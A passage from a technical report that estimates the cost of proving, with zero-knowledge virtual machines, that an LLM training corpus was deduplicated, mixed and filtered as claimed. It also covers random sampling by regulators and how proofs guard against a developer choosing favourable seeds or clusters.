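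The claim also has to specify the number of bands and the number of hashes in each. *DataComp-LM* (2024), which compares ways of building training sets, gives Penedo and colleagues' setting as 14 bands of 9 hashes instead of 8. The extra hash per band would lower the probability of matching two documents with a similarity of 0.75 from 77% to 66%.

### The cost of signatures

Hugging Face's *minhash dedup*, a widely copied type of script, first hashes each shingle to a 32-bit number h. For each hash function, it then computes

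(a · h + b) mod p

where a and b are random numbers particular to that function and p is a prime, usually 2⁶¹ − 1. It keeps the lowest 32 bits and compares them with the smallest value so far.

This 64-bit arithmetic takes about 27 cycles on RISC Zero, which is a 32-bit zkVM. A new shingle starts at every word, so 112 hash functions take about 3,000 cycles per word, or 500 per byte for words of six bytes. A 64-bit zkVM such as SP1 would need slightly less than half as many cycles.

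Running time grows in proportion to the number of hash functions, according to *MinHash + LSH*, the documentation of a deduplication tool, and pipelines vary widely in how many they use. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) uses 9,000, while *DataComp-LM* uses 1,395, chosen to give a similar match curve with fewer hash functions.

| Pipeline | Bands × hashes | Match at 0.75 | Match at 0.80 | Estimated cycles per byte |
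| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penedo and colleagues | 14 × 8 | 77% | 92% | 500 |
| *Olmo 3* | 26 × 11 | 67% | 90% | 1,300 |
| *DataComp-LM* | 93 × 15 | 71% | 96% | 6,300 |
| *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* | 450 × 20 | 76% | 99% | 40,000 |

The extra hashes in the last row mostly give a sharper cut-off, which doesn't seem worth 80 times as many cycles. The estimates assume one shingle per word, but Olmo's shingles are made of tokens, which are shorter than words, so its real figure would be closer to 1,900.

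Hints do not reduce the work of computing signatures. Even if the host supplies the minimum hash, the guest must compute every shingle's hash to check that none is smaller.

Changing the hash functions helps more. The Hugging Face script hashes shingles with SHA-1, for which RISC Zero has no precompile, so this step could take about 2,500 cycles per shingle, or another 400 per byte. SHA-256 with the precompile takes about 100 cycles per shingle. The formula for the 112 hashes could also use 32-bit numbers, which would reduce each hash from 27 cycles to about 6. Together, these changes would bring the total to about 130 cycles per byte. The simpler formula is less random, so the developer should test whether documents still match about as often as the probabilities above predict. As with the integer version of fastText, the developer then has to use the new hash functions to produce the training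 data as well as the proof.

A port can also go wrong without changing the formula. The product a · h often needs more than 64 bits, and the Python script silently drops the excess. A Rust version that keeps all the bits would be mathematically cleaner but would give different signatures.

### Joining the bands

After computing a signature, the guest hashes each band to a short key. Documents with the same key in the same band form a bucket, and every pair in a bucket is a match. The guests find the buckets using the sorted list from exact deduplication, with 14 records per document instead of one.

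Each record takes about 250 cycles, plus 74 to hash the band, for a total of about 4,500 cycles per document, or 0.9 per byte. The part of MinHash that connects documents across the corpus is complicated to organize, but it adds very little to the total cycle count. Nearly all the cycles go into the signatures, which each shard can compute separately.

### Checking the clusters in both directions

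Matches can form chains. Documents 4 and 7 may match in band 2, and documents 7 and 9 in band 11, even though 4 and 9 don't match in any band. Penedo and colleagues put all three in one cluster and keep only one of them. Finding these clusters requires many scattered memory accesses, so it makes sense for the host to find them and supply them as a hint.

A dishonest host could cheat in either direction. It could split a real cluster to keep several copies of a favoured text, or it could add an unrelated document to a cluster as an excuse to delete it. The guests can rule out both if the host gives every document a label, which is the position of the document that its cluster keeps, and a depth, which is the number of matches between it and that document:

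| Document | Label | Depth | Linked through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | Kept |
| 7 | 4 | 1 | Band 2, to document 4 |
| 9 | 4 | 2 | Band 11, to document 7 |
| 12 | 12 | 0 | Kept |

Every band record includes the label, the depth and a flag that marks the document's link. The list is sorted by band, then key, then depth. The guests that read the documents check that:

- a document has depth 0 only if its label is its own position, and the pipeline keeps only documents with depth 0;
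- every other document has exactly one flagged record;
- no label is larger than the document's own position.

The guests that read the sorted list check that:

- all records in a bucket have the same label;
- a flagged record has a greater depth than the first record in its bucket.

Requiring all documents in a bucket to share a label prevents the host from splitting a cluster. If the host gave document 9 its own label to keep it in the corpus, the bucket in band 11 would contain labels 4 and 9, and the check would fail.

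The flags prevent the host from adding a document to a cluster where it doesn't belong. If the host gave document 12 the label 4, document 12 would need a flagged record in a bucket with a document of smaller depth. Document 12 is alone in all its buckets, so no such record exists. Every real member has a real match with a document of smaller depth, and following these matches leads to the document that the cluster keeps.

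The limit on labels means that the first copy in the corpus survives. If the developer lists the newest documents first, this matches Olmo's rule, which keeps the newest copy. Penedo and colleagues instead keep a random document from each cluster, which would require a seed.

### Confirming matches

In addition to using MinHash bands, the Olmo pipeline computes the exact Jaccard similarity of every pair of documents within each cluster of fewer than 500. For larger clusters, it uses stricter MinHash settings, with 200 bands of 31 hashes.

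A guest can compare two documents by going through their sorted shingles side by side. It can check the threshold without floating-point arithmetic, because s ≥ 0.8 is the same as 5 · shared ≥ 4 · total. Comparing two 5,000-byte documents takes about 13,000 cycles, which adds about 1.3 cycles per byte for a cluster of two. A cluster of 499 such documents has 124,251 pairs, and comparing them all would take about 1.6 billion cycles, or about 650 per byte.

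The guest can skip many of these pairs. It only has to confirm the links that hold each final cluster together, to justify removing documents, and compare documents in different clusters, to show that it missed no near-duplicates. If all 499 documents are near-duplicates, they form one cluster, and 498 comparisons are enough.

*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), whose MinHash procedure Olmo broadly follows, confirms matches by edit similarity rather than Jaccard similarity. Edit similarity depends on how many changes turn one text into the other, and the work of computing it grows with the square of the text length. Checking a pair would take millions of cycles instead of 13,000, so Jaccard similarity is much better for a proof.

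Chains can also produce very large clusters. LLM360, a group that builds open language models, reports in *why legacy bucket unionization breaks lsh minhash dedup* that the largest cluster in a set of 1.62 billion web documents had 28.8 million members, of which the usual method keeps one. LLM360 proposes keeping at most one document per bucket instead. Combined with several rounds of MinHash, this kept 64 million more documents and reduced the largest cluster to under 2 million.

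LLM360's rule is also simpler to prove. No bucket may contain two kept documents, and every removed document must share a bucket with a kept one, so the proof needs no labels or depths. However, many selections satisfy the rule, so the host could choose the one that keeps the documents it prefers unless the guest runs LLM360's selection algorithm.

Olmo's last pass, which removes repeated strings of 500 bytes or more, is harder to prove. It sorts every position in the text by the bytes that follow, so the sorted list has one record per byte instead of one or 14 per document. Even at 250 cycles per record, that is several hundred cycles per byte. A developer might reasonably leave this pass out of the proof at first, as long as they disclose the omission in the claim.

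### Proving a data mix

The weight of a source is its share of the training tokens. If the token budget is T, a source with weight w and n available tokens appears w · T / n times on average. In *Olmo 3*, this average is 0.55 for web text, 3 for code and about 4.5 for mathematical web pages. *The Pile* limited each source to at most three repeats.

Take a budget of 10 million tokens and three sources:

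| Source | Available tokens | Weight | Target | Repeats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web | 14 million | 70% | 7 million | 0.5 |
| Code | 0.8 million | 20% | 2 million | 2.5 |
| Encyclopedia | 1 million | 10% | 1 million | 1 |

The program includes the encyclopedia once and all the code twice. To fill the remaining 7 million tokens of web text and 0.4 million of code, it has to sample. It can give each candidate copy a key,

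hash(seed, document, copy number)

sort the candidates by key, and take them in order until the source reaches its target. The host does the sorting, and the guests check it in the same way as for exact copies.

If three guests each process a third of the sorted candidates, they need to know how much the earlier guests took. They keep a counter for each source and pass it on (in millions of tokens):

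| Source | Start | After shard 1 | After shard 2 | After shard 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web | 0 | 4.7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Code | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Encyclopedia | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The aggregator checks that each shard's starting counters match the previous shard's final counters. Without this check, each shard could include all 4.7 million of its web tokens and still have a valid proof that it stayed below 7 million, although the total would be 14 million. The guests can run in parallel because the host gets all the counters from an ordinary run and can give each guest its starting values.

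If a small error is acceptable, the developer can skip the sort and the running counters. Each guest keeps every web document whose key falls in the lower half of the possible range, and the aggregator adds up the totals. With 14,000 web documents of 1,000 tokens each, the result would typically miss the target by about 59,000 tokens, or just under 1%.

The program sorts the selected copies again by a new key to shuffle them. Without this shuffle, a developer could group certain documents together or put them at the end of training.

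If each leaf of the Merkle tree includes the text's hash, source and token count, the guests can do the mixing from the leaves alone, without reading the text. Selecting, shuffling and building the new tree would take roughly 700 cycles per copy, or 0.14 cycles per byte.

Real mixes often depend on earlier stages. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a collection of Portuguese web text, repeats a document more times if it had more near-duplicates, up to a limit, so the deduplication proof would have to output the size of each cluster. *Olmo 3* divides each of 24 topics into 20 equal groups by quality and sets a repeat rate for each group. For each topic, the guest could take the 19 scores that separate the groups as hints and count the documents between them to check that the groups are equal without another sort. The 480 repeat rates come from a formula with exponentials, but the guest can take the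 finished rates as settings instead of computing them.

The estimates for both stages, for documents of 5,000 bytes, are:

| Step | Cycles per document | Cycles per byte |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact copies | 250 | 0.05 |
| MinHash signatures, 112 hashes, usual formula with SHA-256 | 2.6 million | 520 |
| MinHash signatures, 112 hashes, 32-bit formula with SHA-256 | 650,000 | 130 |
| Joining bands and checking clusters | 4,500 | 0.9 |
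| Selecting and shuffling | 700 | 0.14 |

Like the earlier estimates, these count instructions and leave out the cycles spent moving memory pages. Even with the faster formula, the signatures take about three times as many cycles as language identification and tokenization together, so they are the obvious place to look for reductions.

### Who chooses the seed

A proof can show that the program used a certain seed but not that the developer chose it fairly. Suppose a developer wants to keep ten particular web documents out of the mix above, which includes half of the web text. A random seed has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of excluding all ten. The developer can try a few thousand seeds in well under a second, pick one that does, and produce a valid proof.

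If the developer learns the seed before committing to the corpus, and a document's key depends on its text or position, the developer can still add a space or move the document until its key gives the desired result. Using a hash of the corpus commitment as the seed has the same weakness, because any small change to the corpus gives a new seed to try.

The permutation check can safely get its random number from such a hash because each attempt to cheat succeeds with a probability of only about 2⁻²²⁰, so even a few trillion attempts would almost certainly fail. With sampling, the outcome a cheating developer needs is far more likely, and the developer could find it by retrying.

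The developer should therefore commit to the corpus first and then get the seed from someone else. The seed could come from a regulator or from a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes random numbers at fixed times. The regulator should keep a record of every commitment. Otherwise, a developer that disliked its seed could commit to a slightly different corpus to get a new seed.

### Quotas in verifiable fine-tuning

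The fine-tuning system of Akgül and colleagues includes a related design for limiting what a model trains on. Each example belongs to one or more bins, such as "medical" or "finance". For each pass through the data, called an epoch, the proof shows that

Σₜ M · eₜ ≤ γ

Here eₜ marks the examples in training step t, M assigns examples to bins, and γ lists the maximum for each bin. One policy allows at most 600 medical and 1,800 safety examples per epoch. The verifier learns that the totals stay within the limits but does not see the examples.

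The system samples in one of two modes. In public mode, the verifier knows the seed and can work out which examples each step should use. In private mode, the choices stay hidden, and the proof shows only that the examples belong to the committed dataset and respect the quotas. Private mode increases proving time by 6.4% and derives its random choices from a secret number recorded with the prover's private data. A trainer who picks that number can search for a convenient sample, just as a developer can with a mixing seed.

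The quotas are also only upper limits, so a run with no safety examples would satisfy them. To prove a declared data mix, the system would need minimums too, or exact targets like the ones in the example above.

There is little evidence that the design works. Akgül and colleagues tested it on sets of 200,000 and 120,000 instruction and response pairs, far smaller than Olmo's mix, and trained only small adapters added to a model. The paper names neither the base model nor the proof software and links to no code. It reports no quota violations, but its pipeline stops whenever a violation occurs, so completed runs could not contain any. The step counts are also inconsistent, since one pass over 200,000 pairs in batches of 64 takes 3,125 steps, but the results describe epochs of 10,000 steps. Proving running totals against declared limits is a sound idea that would carry over to a zkVM guest,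 but the reported performance is not a reliable basis for estimating how much computation that would take.

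## Estimating the cost, for the whole corpus or a random sample

With the faster methods for each stage, proving language identification, deduplication, mixing and tokenization takes about 180 cycles per byte of text. MinHash signatures account for 130 of these, tokenization for 25 and language identification for 20. Reading, hashing and sorting make up the rest. The cost of proving a corpus is then

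cost = (bytes × cycles per byte ÷ cycles proved per GPU-second) × price per GPU-second + recursion

A GPU-second is one second of work by one graphics processor (GPU), the usual hardware for making proofs. There appear to be no published proving times for text preprocessing, so the speed and price have to be estimated from proofs of other programs, mostly blockchain software.

### How many cycles a GPU proves per second

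Companies that build zkVMs quote proving speed in megahertz (MHz), or millions of cycles proved per second. The fastest figures from 2026 are for OpenVM. *Faster Real-Time Proving with OpenVM 2.0 Beta* (Sun, 2026) reports 19.4 MHz on one RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, and 964 MHz on 64 of them, or 15.1 MHz per card. Three months earlier, *Proving Ethereum in Real Time with OpenVM 2.0* (Sun, 2026) reported 139 MHz on 16 cards, or 8.7 MHz per card.

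In 2025, ZKsync compared its own zkVM, Airbender, with SP1 Turbo and RISC Zero on an H100, a data-centre GPU. According to Succinct's *SP1 Hypercube Is Now Live on Mainnet*, the current version of SP1 is four times as fast as Turbo on programs that mostly compute and twice as fast on those that mostly call precompiles. Jolt does not need a GPU, and a16z crypto's *Jolt gets a 6× speedup* reports a speed of over 1 MHz on a 32-core processor.

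Cycles also differ in how long they take to prove. In *Measuring Per-Opcode Proving Time*, Oshitani timed individual Ethereum operations in SP1 5.2.3 on four RTX 4090 cards. The time per cycle ranged from 63 nanoseconds for removing a value from a stack to about 930 for an elliptic-curve addition, probably because some operations use precompiles. A preprocessing guest calls the SHA-256 precompile constantly, so its cycles may take longer than average. Proving time also depends on the zkVM. Oshitani found SHA-256 about ten times as fast in RISC Zero as in SP1.

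| zkVM | Hardware | MHz in total | MHz per GPU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVM 2.0 Beta | 1 RTX 5090 | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| OpenVM 2.0 Beta | 64 RTX 5090s | 964 | 15.1 |
| Airbender (2025) | 1 H100 | 21.8 | 21.8 |
| SP1 Turbo (2025) | 1 H100 | 3.45 | 3.45 |
| RISC Zero (2025) | 1 H100 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| SP1 5.2.3 | 4 RTX 4090s | 1.1–15.9 | 0.3–4.0 |
| Jolt | 32-core processor | Over 1 | No GPU |

Most of these numbers come from companies measuring their own products. The OpenVM figures are for CoreMark, a small benchmark for embedded processors that, unlike a language classifier, does not read scattered entries in a 64 MB table. Ethereum Foundation's *benchmarking zkvms* warns that many public speed claims are based on toy programs such as Fibonacci calculators.

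The H100 figures for all three zkVMs also leave out recursion. On one H100, Airbender proved an average Ethereum block in about 17 seconds without recursion and 35 with it. Airbender is six times as fast as SP1 Turbo without recursion, but only 2.5 to 4 times as fast with it.

### Ethereum blocks as a check

Proving an Ethereum block is a better guide to cost than CoreMark, because the guest is a large real program and the published times include recursion. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Sepolia Trial Produces Block Proofs in 6 to 7 Seconds* describes a test from October 2026 on Sepolia, an Ethereum test network. Tau Lepton, a research engineer at the Ethereum Foundation, assigned eight RTX 5090s to each of two programs that process blocks. OpenVM took six to seven seconds per block, or about 52 GPU-seconds across its eight cards, and had generated more than 36,000 proofs.

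The number of cycles per block comes from a different system. In The Block's *Succinct introduces zkVM ‘SP1 Hypercube,’ claims real-time Ethereum proving*, Succinct's head of cryptography puts the number at over 600 million. Succinct's demonstration block used 32 million gas, Ethereum's unit of computation. The limit is now 60 million gas per block, but Ethereum aims to fill blocks only halfway on average, so 600 million cycles is still a reasonable figure. Dividing 600 million cycles by 52 GPU-seconds gives 11.5 million cycles per GPU-second.

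This estimate combines SP1's cycle count with OpenVM's speed on a test network, whose blocks may be lighter than real ones. However, Sun reports the same average for real Ethereum blocks, 6.5 seconds on eight cards, and the estimate is slightly below OpenVM's CoreMark speed, as expected when recursion is included. It is probably right to within a factor of two.

For SP1, the available figures give only a lower limit on proving speed. Succinct's *SP1 Hypercube Achieves Real Time Proving with 16 GPUs* reports that 99.7% of blocks took less than 12 seconds to prove on 16 RTX 5090s, which implies at least 3 million cycles per GPU-second for a typical block.

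Proving speeds are still rising. *Proving Ethereum in Real Time on 4 GPUs* (Sun, 2026) reports that a preview of OpenVM 2.1 takes an average of 5.0 seconds per block on four GPUs, or about 30 million cycles per GPU-second. The preview is not meant for production, so the estimates below use 11.5 million.

### The price of a billion cycles

Ethproofs (2025), an Ethereum Foundation team that tracks block proofs, publishes a median rental price for the RTX 5090, typically $0.37 to $0.47 per hour. Proving a billion cycles, including recursion, takes 87 GPU-seconds, which costs about 1 cent at $0.42 per hour.

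The market price is higher. Boundless reports a median of 4 cents per billion cycles, 73% less than when its network launched. Blockworks' *RISC Zero launches Boundless testnet on Base* describes Boundless as RISC Zero's marketplace for zkVM proofs. This price fits the cycle counts in this estimate better because most of them rely on RISC Zero's documentation.

A developer with a secret corpus could not use this market, because the independent operators who make the proofs would see the text. Nor could it use the rental site behind the Ethproofs price, where the cards belong to strangers. The developer would have to use its own GPUs or rent from a provider it trusts. At $2 per GPU-hour, the price Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume, a billion cycles would cost about 5 cents at the same speed. A range of 1 to 4 cents therefore seems fair, and the higher figure is more realistic for a developer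 that has to rent.

These prices will go out of date quickly. Ethproofs (2025) says that the cost of proving a block fell from $1.69 to less than a cent during 2025.

### How proving compares with ordinary execution

The overhead of proving a program's execution, compared with simply running the program, has also fallen sharply. In *Building Jolt*, Zhu and Ragsdale put it at about 100 million times for earlier zkVMs and less than a million times for the first release of Jolt. On a laptop chip, that release proved programs about as fast as a 100 kHz processor could run them.

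A modern processor core runs about 3 billion instructions per second, so proving took about 30,000 times as long as running. Proving also used about 16 cores, which brings the overhead to about 480,000 times the original computation. By the same calculation, the later version of Jolt that proves 1 million cycles per second on 32 cores has an overhead of about 100,000 times. The Jolt team's latest figure is 10,000 times.

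Other recent sources give higher numbers. A post on the blog of SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, says that proving takes 100,000 to a million times longer than running the program. *ZK-Tracer* (Cui, Wen and colleagues, 2026) says that zkVMs can be hundreds of thousands to millions of times slower, but it cites earlier work for this, and its own tests used SP1 1.0.1, which is several major versions old. A slowdown of 10,000 to 100,000 times seems more likely for the fastest current systems.

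The difference in money is smaller, because a GPU does much more arithmetic per dollar than an ordinary processor. If a core rents for 4 cents an hour, running a billion instructions costs about 0.0004 cents. If proving them costs 1 cent, that is roughly 2,700 times as much.

Faster GPUs will not reduce this ratio indefinitely. Cui and colleagues found that running the guest and recording its trace took 20% to 30% of SP1's total time. That work runs on the CPU, so its share grows as the GPU part gets faster. It already seems to limit OpenVM's speed, since most of the speedup in version 2.1 came from a better way of running the guest, by translating it into C and compiling that for the host's CPU.

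### From 1 GB to 60 TB

At 180 cycles per byte and 11.5 million cycles per GPU-second, the estimates are:

| Text | Cycles | GPU-hours | Cost at 1 cent per billion cycles | Cost at 4 cents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 GB | 180 billion | 4.3 | $1.80 | $7.20 |
| 1 TB | 180 trillion | 4,300 | $1,800 | $7,200 |
| 60 TB | 10.8 quadrillion | 260,000 | $108,000 | $432,000 |

The last row covers about 15 trillion tokens, roughly what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. A thousand cards would take 11 days. If secrecy were not a problem, Boundless could do the job in 27 days using its entire stated capacity of 400 trillion cycles per day.

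Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite estimates of $60 million to $120 million for that training run. Proving the preprocessing would add 0.1% to 0.4% to a $100 million budget. They expect their own method of verifying the training to cost $2 million to $10 million, mostly because it slows training by making the GPUs compute in a fixed order.

Cycles per byte affect the cost more than any other input. If a developer ported its code without much care, using emulated floating-point arithmetic, a standard MinHash script and a tokenizer that merges every piece, the guest would need about 5,000 cycles per byte. Proving 60 TB would then cost $3 million to $12 million. Proving RefinedWeb's 9,000 MinHash functions alone would cost $24 million to $96 million, which at the upper end is about as much as the training run. Price is uncertain by only a factor of four or five, and speed by less. The developer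 also has the most control over cycles per byte, since it can rewrite its code but can do little about the price of GPUs.

The cycle counts are themselves rough, so a developer should measure a few gigabytes before relying on any of these totals.

### Starting from the raw crawl

The 60 TB is text that survived filtering. To prove the filtering, a developer has to start from a larger collection. Olmo 3's web data began as 252.6 billion documents, which would total about 1,260 TB at 5,000 bytes of text each. The real figure is probably lower, because many documents that failed the length limits must have been very short.

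Fortunately, most documents drop out before the stages that take the most cycles:

| Step | Documents | Text | Cycles per byte | Cost at 1 cent per billion cycles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read everything and check length | 252.6 billion | 1,260 TB | 5.5 | $70,000 |
| Identify the language | 44.9 billion | 225 TB | 21 | $45,000 |
| Find near-duplicates | 12.8 billion | 64 TB | 132 | $85,000 |
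| Tokenize what remains | 9.7 billion | 49 TB | 28 | $15,000 |
| Total | | | | $215,000 |

At 4 cents per billion cycles, the total would be $860,000. The first row assumes that checking length takes about as many cycles as counting spaces.

The table leaves out the filters for symbols, repetition and boilerplate, which run on up to 149 billion documents. If they took 50 cycles per byte altogether, they would add $373,000 at 1 cent, more than the table's total. A developer should therefore run the simplest filters first, even if the order doesn't change the final corpus. The developer could also begin the proof after these filters, but then nobody could check what the filters removed.

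The Olmo team spent about $11,300 on compute for filtering. Proving the same filters, including those missing from the table, would cost about $490,000 at the lower price, or roughly 40 times as much. That is far below the ratio of 2,700 for individual instructions, probably in part because much of the original cost was for work the guest does not have to prove, such as decompressing files and moving data. The estimate for the missing filters could also be too low.

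### Checking a random sample

For stages that treat each document separately, a regulator can check a random sample instead. Suppose the developer handled a fraction f of documents incorrectly. A randomly chosen document reveals nothing wrong with probability 1 − f, so the fault escapes k independent checks with probability

(1 − f)ᵏ

To detect it with 99% probability, the regulator needs k = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − f) checks. For a corpus of 12 billion documents, or 60 TB, this gives:

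| Faulty fraction | Faulty documents | Checks needed | Approximate cost at 1 cent per billion cycles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 120 million | 459 | Less than 1 cent |
| 0.1% | 12 million | 4,603 | 1 cent |
| One in a million | 12,000 | 4.6 million | $12 |

The estimate covers language identification and tokenization, at about 250,000 cycles per document. That includes checking two Merkle paths, which link the document to the input and output roots. Proving both stages for all 12 billion documents would cost about $29,000.

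The number of checks needed depends on the fraction of documents that are faulty, not on the size of the corpus, so very rare faults are still hard to find. To have a 99% chance of finding at least one of 100 bad documents, the regulator has to check about 4.5% of the corpus, and if there is only one bad document, it has to check 99%. If the regulator is mainly worried about one kind of text, such as hazardous biology, it should sample that group separately, because the developer could mishandle the entire group while affecting fewer than one in a thousand documents overall.

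The developer must commit to its input, decisions and output before the regulator draws the sample. Otherwise it could treat the sampled documents correctly and cheat on the rest. If the sample comes from a hash of the commitment instead of from the regulator, a 1% chance of escaping detection is far too high, because the developer can keep retrying until a sample misses the fault, as with a mixing seed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that, for a fault in 1% of entries, reducing the chance to 2⁻¹²⁸, the usual standard for a proof system, takes 8,840 checks. Their default is 4,605 checks, which leaves a chance of 10⁻²⁰.

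With so few documents to prove, careful porting matters much less. Even with emulated floating-point arithmetic and a tokenizer that merges every piece, 4.6 million checks would cost about $1,000. The guest would still have to reproduce the original program's rounding exactly.

For a few hundred documents, the developer may not need a zkVM. It could show the regulator the 459 documents and their Merkle paths in confidence, and the regulator could run the original code on them. A zkVM is useful when the developer cannot show even that many documents, or when people other than the regulator want to check the result.

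### Why the sample needs both kept and dropped documents

If the regulator samples only the output, it can find pages that the filter should have removed, but not pages that the developer wrongly dropped. A developer could remove all articles critical of its company and claim that the language filter removed them. The regulator therefore has to sample the input as well.

Checking dropped documents may take extra draws. Olmo's language filter removed 6.2 billion of at least 44.9 billion documents, or about 14%, so a sample of 459 from the input would contain about 63 dropped documents. If 1% of all dropped documents were wrongly dropped, the regulator would have only a 47% chance of noticing. It should keep drawing until it has 459 dropped documents, which would take about 3,300 draws.

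Sampling the input also cannot reveal documents that the developer added to the output from elsewhere. To make such additions detectable, the developer can commit to a record for each input document that gives the decision and, if the document was kept, its position in the output. Each output document also includes its position in the input. For each document sampled from the input or the output, the guest checks that the two positions match. An added document fails this check because it either has no source or points to an input document whose record gives a different output position.

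### Sampling and deduplication

A random sample of documents is unlikely to reveal missed duplicates, because it rarely contains both copies. Suppose deduplication missed 60 million pairs in a corpus of 12 billion documents, so that 1% of the documents belong to such a pair. A sample of 459 documents would have about a 1 in 11 million chance of containing both copies from at least one pair. Raising that chance to 99% would take a sample of 3.3 million documents.

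Dropped documents are easier to check than kept ones. The developer can point to the document that each one matched, and the guest can compare the two. To confirm that the developer was right to keep a document, the guest would have to check that no match exists anywhere in the corpus.

However, the developer can combine sampling with a full proof. Each MinHash signature depends on only one document, so the regulator can check a sample of signatures. The developer then proves the rest of deduplication (sorting the signatures' bands and checking the clusters) for the whole corpus. That takes about 5,000 cycles per document, including reading the committed signatures, and would cost $600 to $2,400 for 12 billion documents. Proving all the signatures would cost at least $78,000.

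A developer could use the same approach for the whole pipeline, proving sorting and mixing in full and letting the regulator sample 4.6 million documents for language identification, signatures and tokenization. The total for 60 TB would be less than $1,000 at 1 cent per billion cycles and less than $3,000 at 4 cents, compared with $108,000 to $432,000 for a full proof. However, a developer who forged the signatures of a thousand documents to keep duplicates would have about a two in three chance of going undetected.

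### Sampling the training data itself

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose sampling for a different purpose. In what they call a data-content attestation, the developer commits before training to a claim about its dataset, such as that a public classifier flags less than a stated fraction of it. A zkVM guest opens randomly chosen entries of the committed dataset and runs the classifier on each. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, to put a limit on the flagged fraction of the whole dataset:

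P(true fraction ≥ sampled fraction + ε) ≤ e^(−2kε²)

For a margin ε of one percentage point and 99% confidence, k is about 23,000. If the classifier flags 0.3% of the sample, the developer can claim with that confidence that it would flag less than 1.3% of the whole corpus. A margin of 0.1 points takes 2.3 million documents. These samples are much larger than the 459 documents used to check a filter, because one wrong decision is enough to expose a faulty filter, while here the regulator is estimating a share of the corpus. With a small classifier like fastText's, the 23,000-document sample would still cost only a few cents to prove. A large neural network would need far more computation per document.

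The attestation covers the model's actual training data only if the developer also proves parts of the training run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would open the inputs of randomly chosen training steps and check that they belong to the committed dataset. If a developer secretly trains on α times as much data as it declared, each check misses this with probability 1/α. Seven checks are enough to detect a doubling of the data with 99% probability, and 49 are enough to detect an extra 10% with the same probability.

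Harmful text hidden inside the committed dataset is harder to catch. Claims about such content are expected to require close to 500 challenges to the training run. If each challenge requires proving a full training step, at about $14,000 per step, the total is about $7 million. Nearly all of that pays for proving the training rather than classifying documents.

For a regulator that only wants to know whether much hazardous text remains in the training data, a data-content attestation is a more direct test than a proof that a particular filter ran, provided the public classifier recognizes such text well. The attestation does not require the raw crawl, a port of the pipeline or any proof of deduplication, but it does not show which program prepared the data or what that program removed.

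## Choosing between general-purpose code, precompiles and custom circuits

Proving all four stages for a 60 TB corpus would cost an estimated $108,000 to $432,000 if everything except hashing runs as ordinary guest code. A developer could reduce this cost by writing a precompile for the steps that take the most cycles, or by moving a step out of the zkVM and proving it with a separate custom circuit. Whether either is worth the effort depends on how much it saves, how often the pipeline changes and how many times the developer will generate the proof.

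### One multiplication in cycles and constraints

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues compare the options for a single multiply-accumulate, which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Neural networks consist mostly of this operation. Emulating the floating-point version takes about 1,000 RISC-V cycles, while a precompile needs about 90 constraints.

The 11-fold ratio between 1,000 cycles and 90 constraints understates the precompile's advantage, because proving one cycle takes many constraints. Even an addition in SP1 needs a dozen checks on the numbers alone, and more on the registers and the instruction. If a cycle takes about 40 constraints in all, 1,000 cycles take 40,000 constraints, or about 440 times the precompile's 90.

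The estimate of 1,000 cycles may be too high. RISC Zero's documentation lists an emulated floating-point operation at 60 to 140 cycles, so a multiplication and an addition should take about 200 cycles, plus some to load the numbers. That would reduce the ratio to about 90. Either way, the precompile needs far less proving work for this operation.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect their whole design to save much more, typically a factor of 10,000 to a million, but most of that saving comes from sampling. To check a matrix product with 4,096 rows and columns, they would recompute 4,605 of its 16.8 million entries, which cuts the work by a factor of about 3,600. A guest without any precompile could sample the same way.

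Constraint counts are not always comparable with each other either. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate 7,500 constraints for one 64-byte block of SHA-256. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Frameworks* (2025), a survey that benchmarks proof software, counts 59,281 for a 64-byte input. Standard padding extends that input to two blocks, so the survey's circuit uses about 30,000 constraints per block, four times the first estimate. That circuit uses a format called R1CS, in which each constraint can contain only one multiplication. XORing two 32-bit numbers, a basic step in SHA-256, takes 32 such constraints, one per bit. A format with lookup tables can handle several bits at once.

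### The same hash function in circuits and zkVMs

Proving time is a better measure than either unit. *Benchmarks Report* (2026) tests 15 proof systems on the same eight-core Apple M1 computer. One of the tasks is to prove a SHA-256 hash of 2,048 bytes, a little less than half of a typical web document:

| System | Type | Proving time | Memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binius | Circuit | 0.10 seconds | 160 MB |
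| Spartan2 | Circuit | 0.52 seconds | 1.9 GB |
| Expander | Circuit | 0.54 seconds | 7 GB |
| Ligetron | zkVM | About 5 seconds | 140 MB |
| Miden | zkVM | 35.6 seconds | 11.1 GB |

Miden took about 350 times as long as Binius and 68 times as long as Spartan2. These ratios are only a rough guide for preprocessing because neither Miden nor Ligetron runs RISC-V code, and SP1 is not among the 15 systems.

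Timings of short tasks also tend to measure a system's fixed overhead. In timings published by Starknet, a blockchain with its own proof system, SP1 took only 1.7 times as long to prove 131,072 steps of a Fibonacci program as to prove 32,768. A zkVM that looks very slow on 2,048 bytes may therefore do better on a gigabyte.

The result reverses when the zkVM has the right precompile. Miden has one for elliptic curves and proved a digital signature in 0.35 seconds, while the circuit systems Barretenberg and ProveKit took 1.14 and 2.35 seconds. *vApps* (2025), a paper on SP1, reports that precompiles typically improve compute-heavy operations by orders of magnitude. Moving an operation to a custom circuit may therefore gain little or nothing if the zkVM already has a good precompile for it.

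A developer with a secret corpus also has fewer circuit systems to choose from, because seven of the 15 do not hide their inputs. Only ProveKit and Ligetron are zero-knowledge, resist attacks by quantum computers and reach the usual 128-bit security level.

### Proving hashes in bulk with Flock

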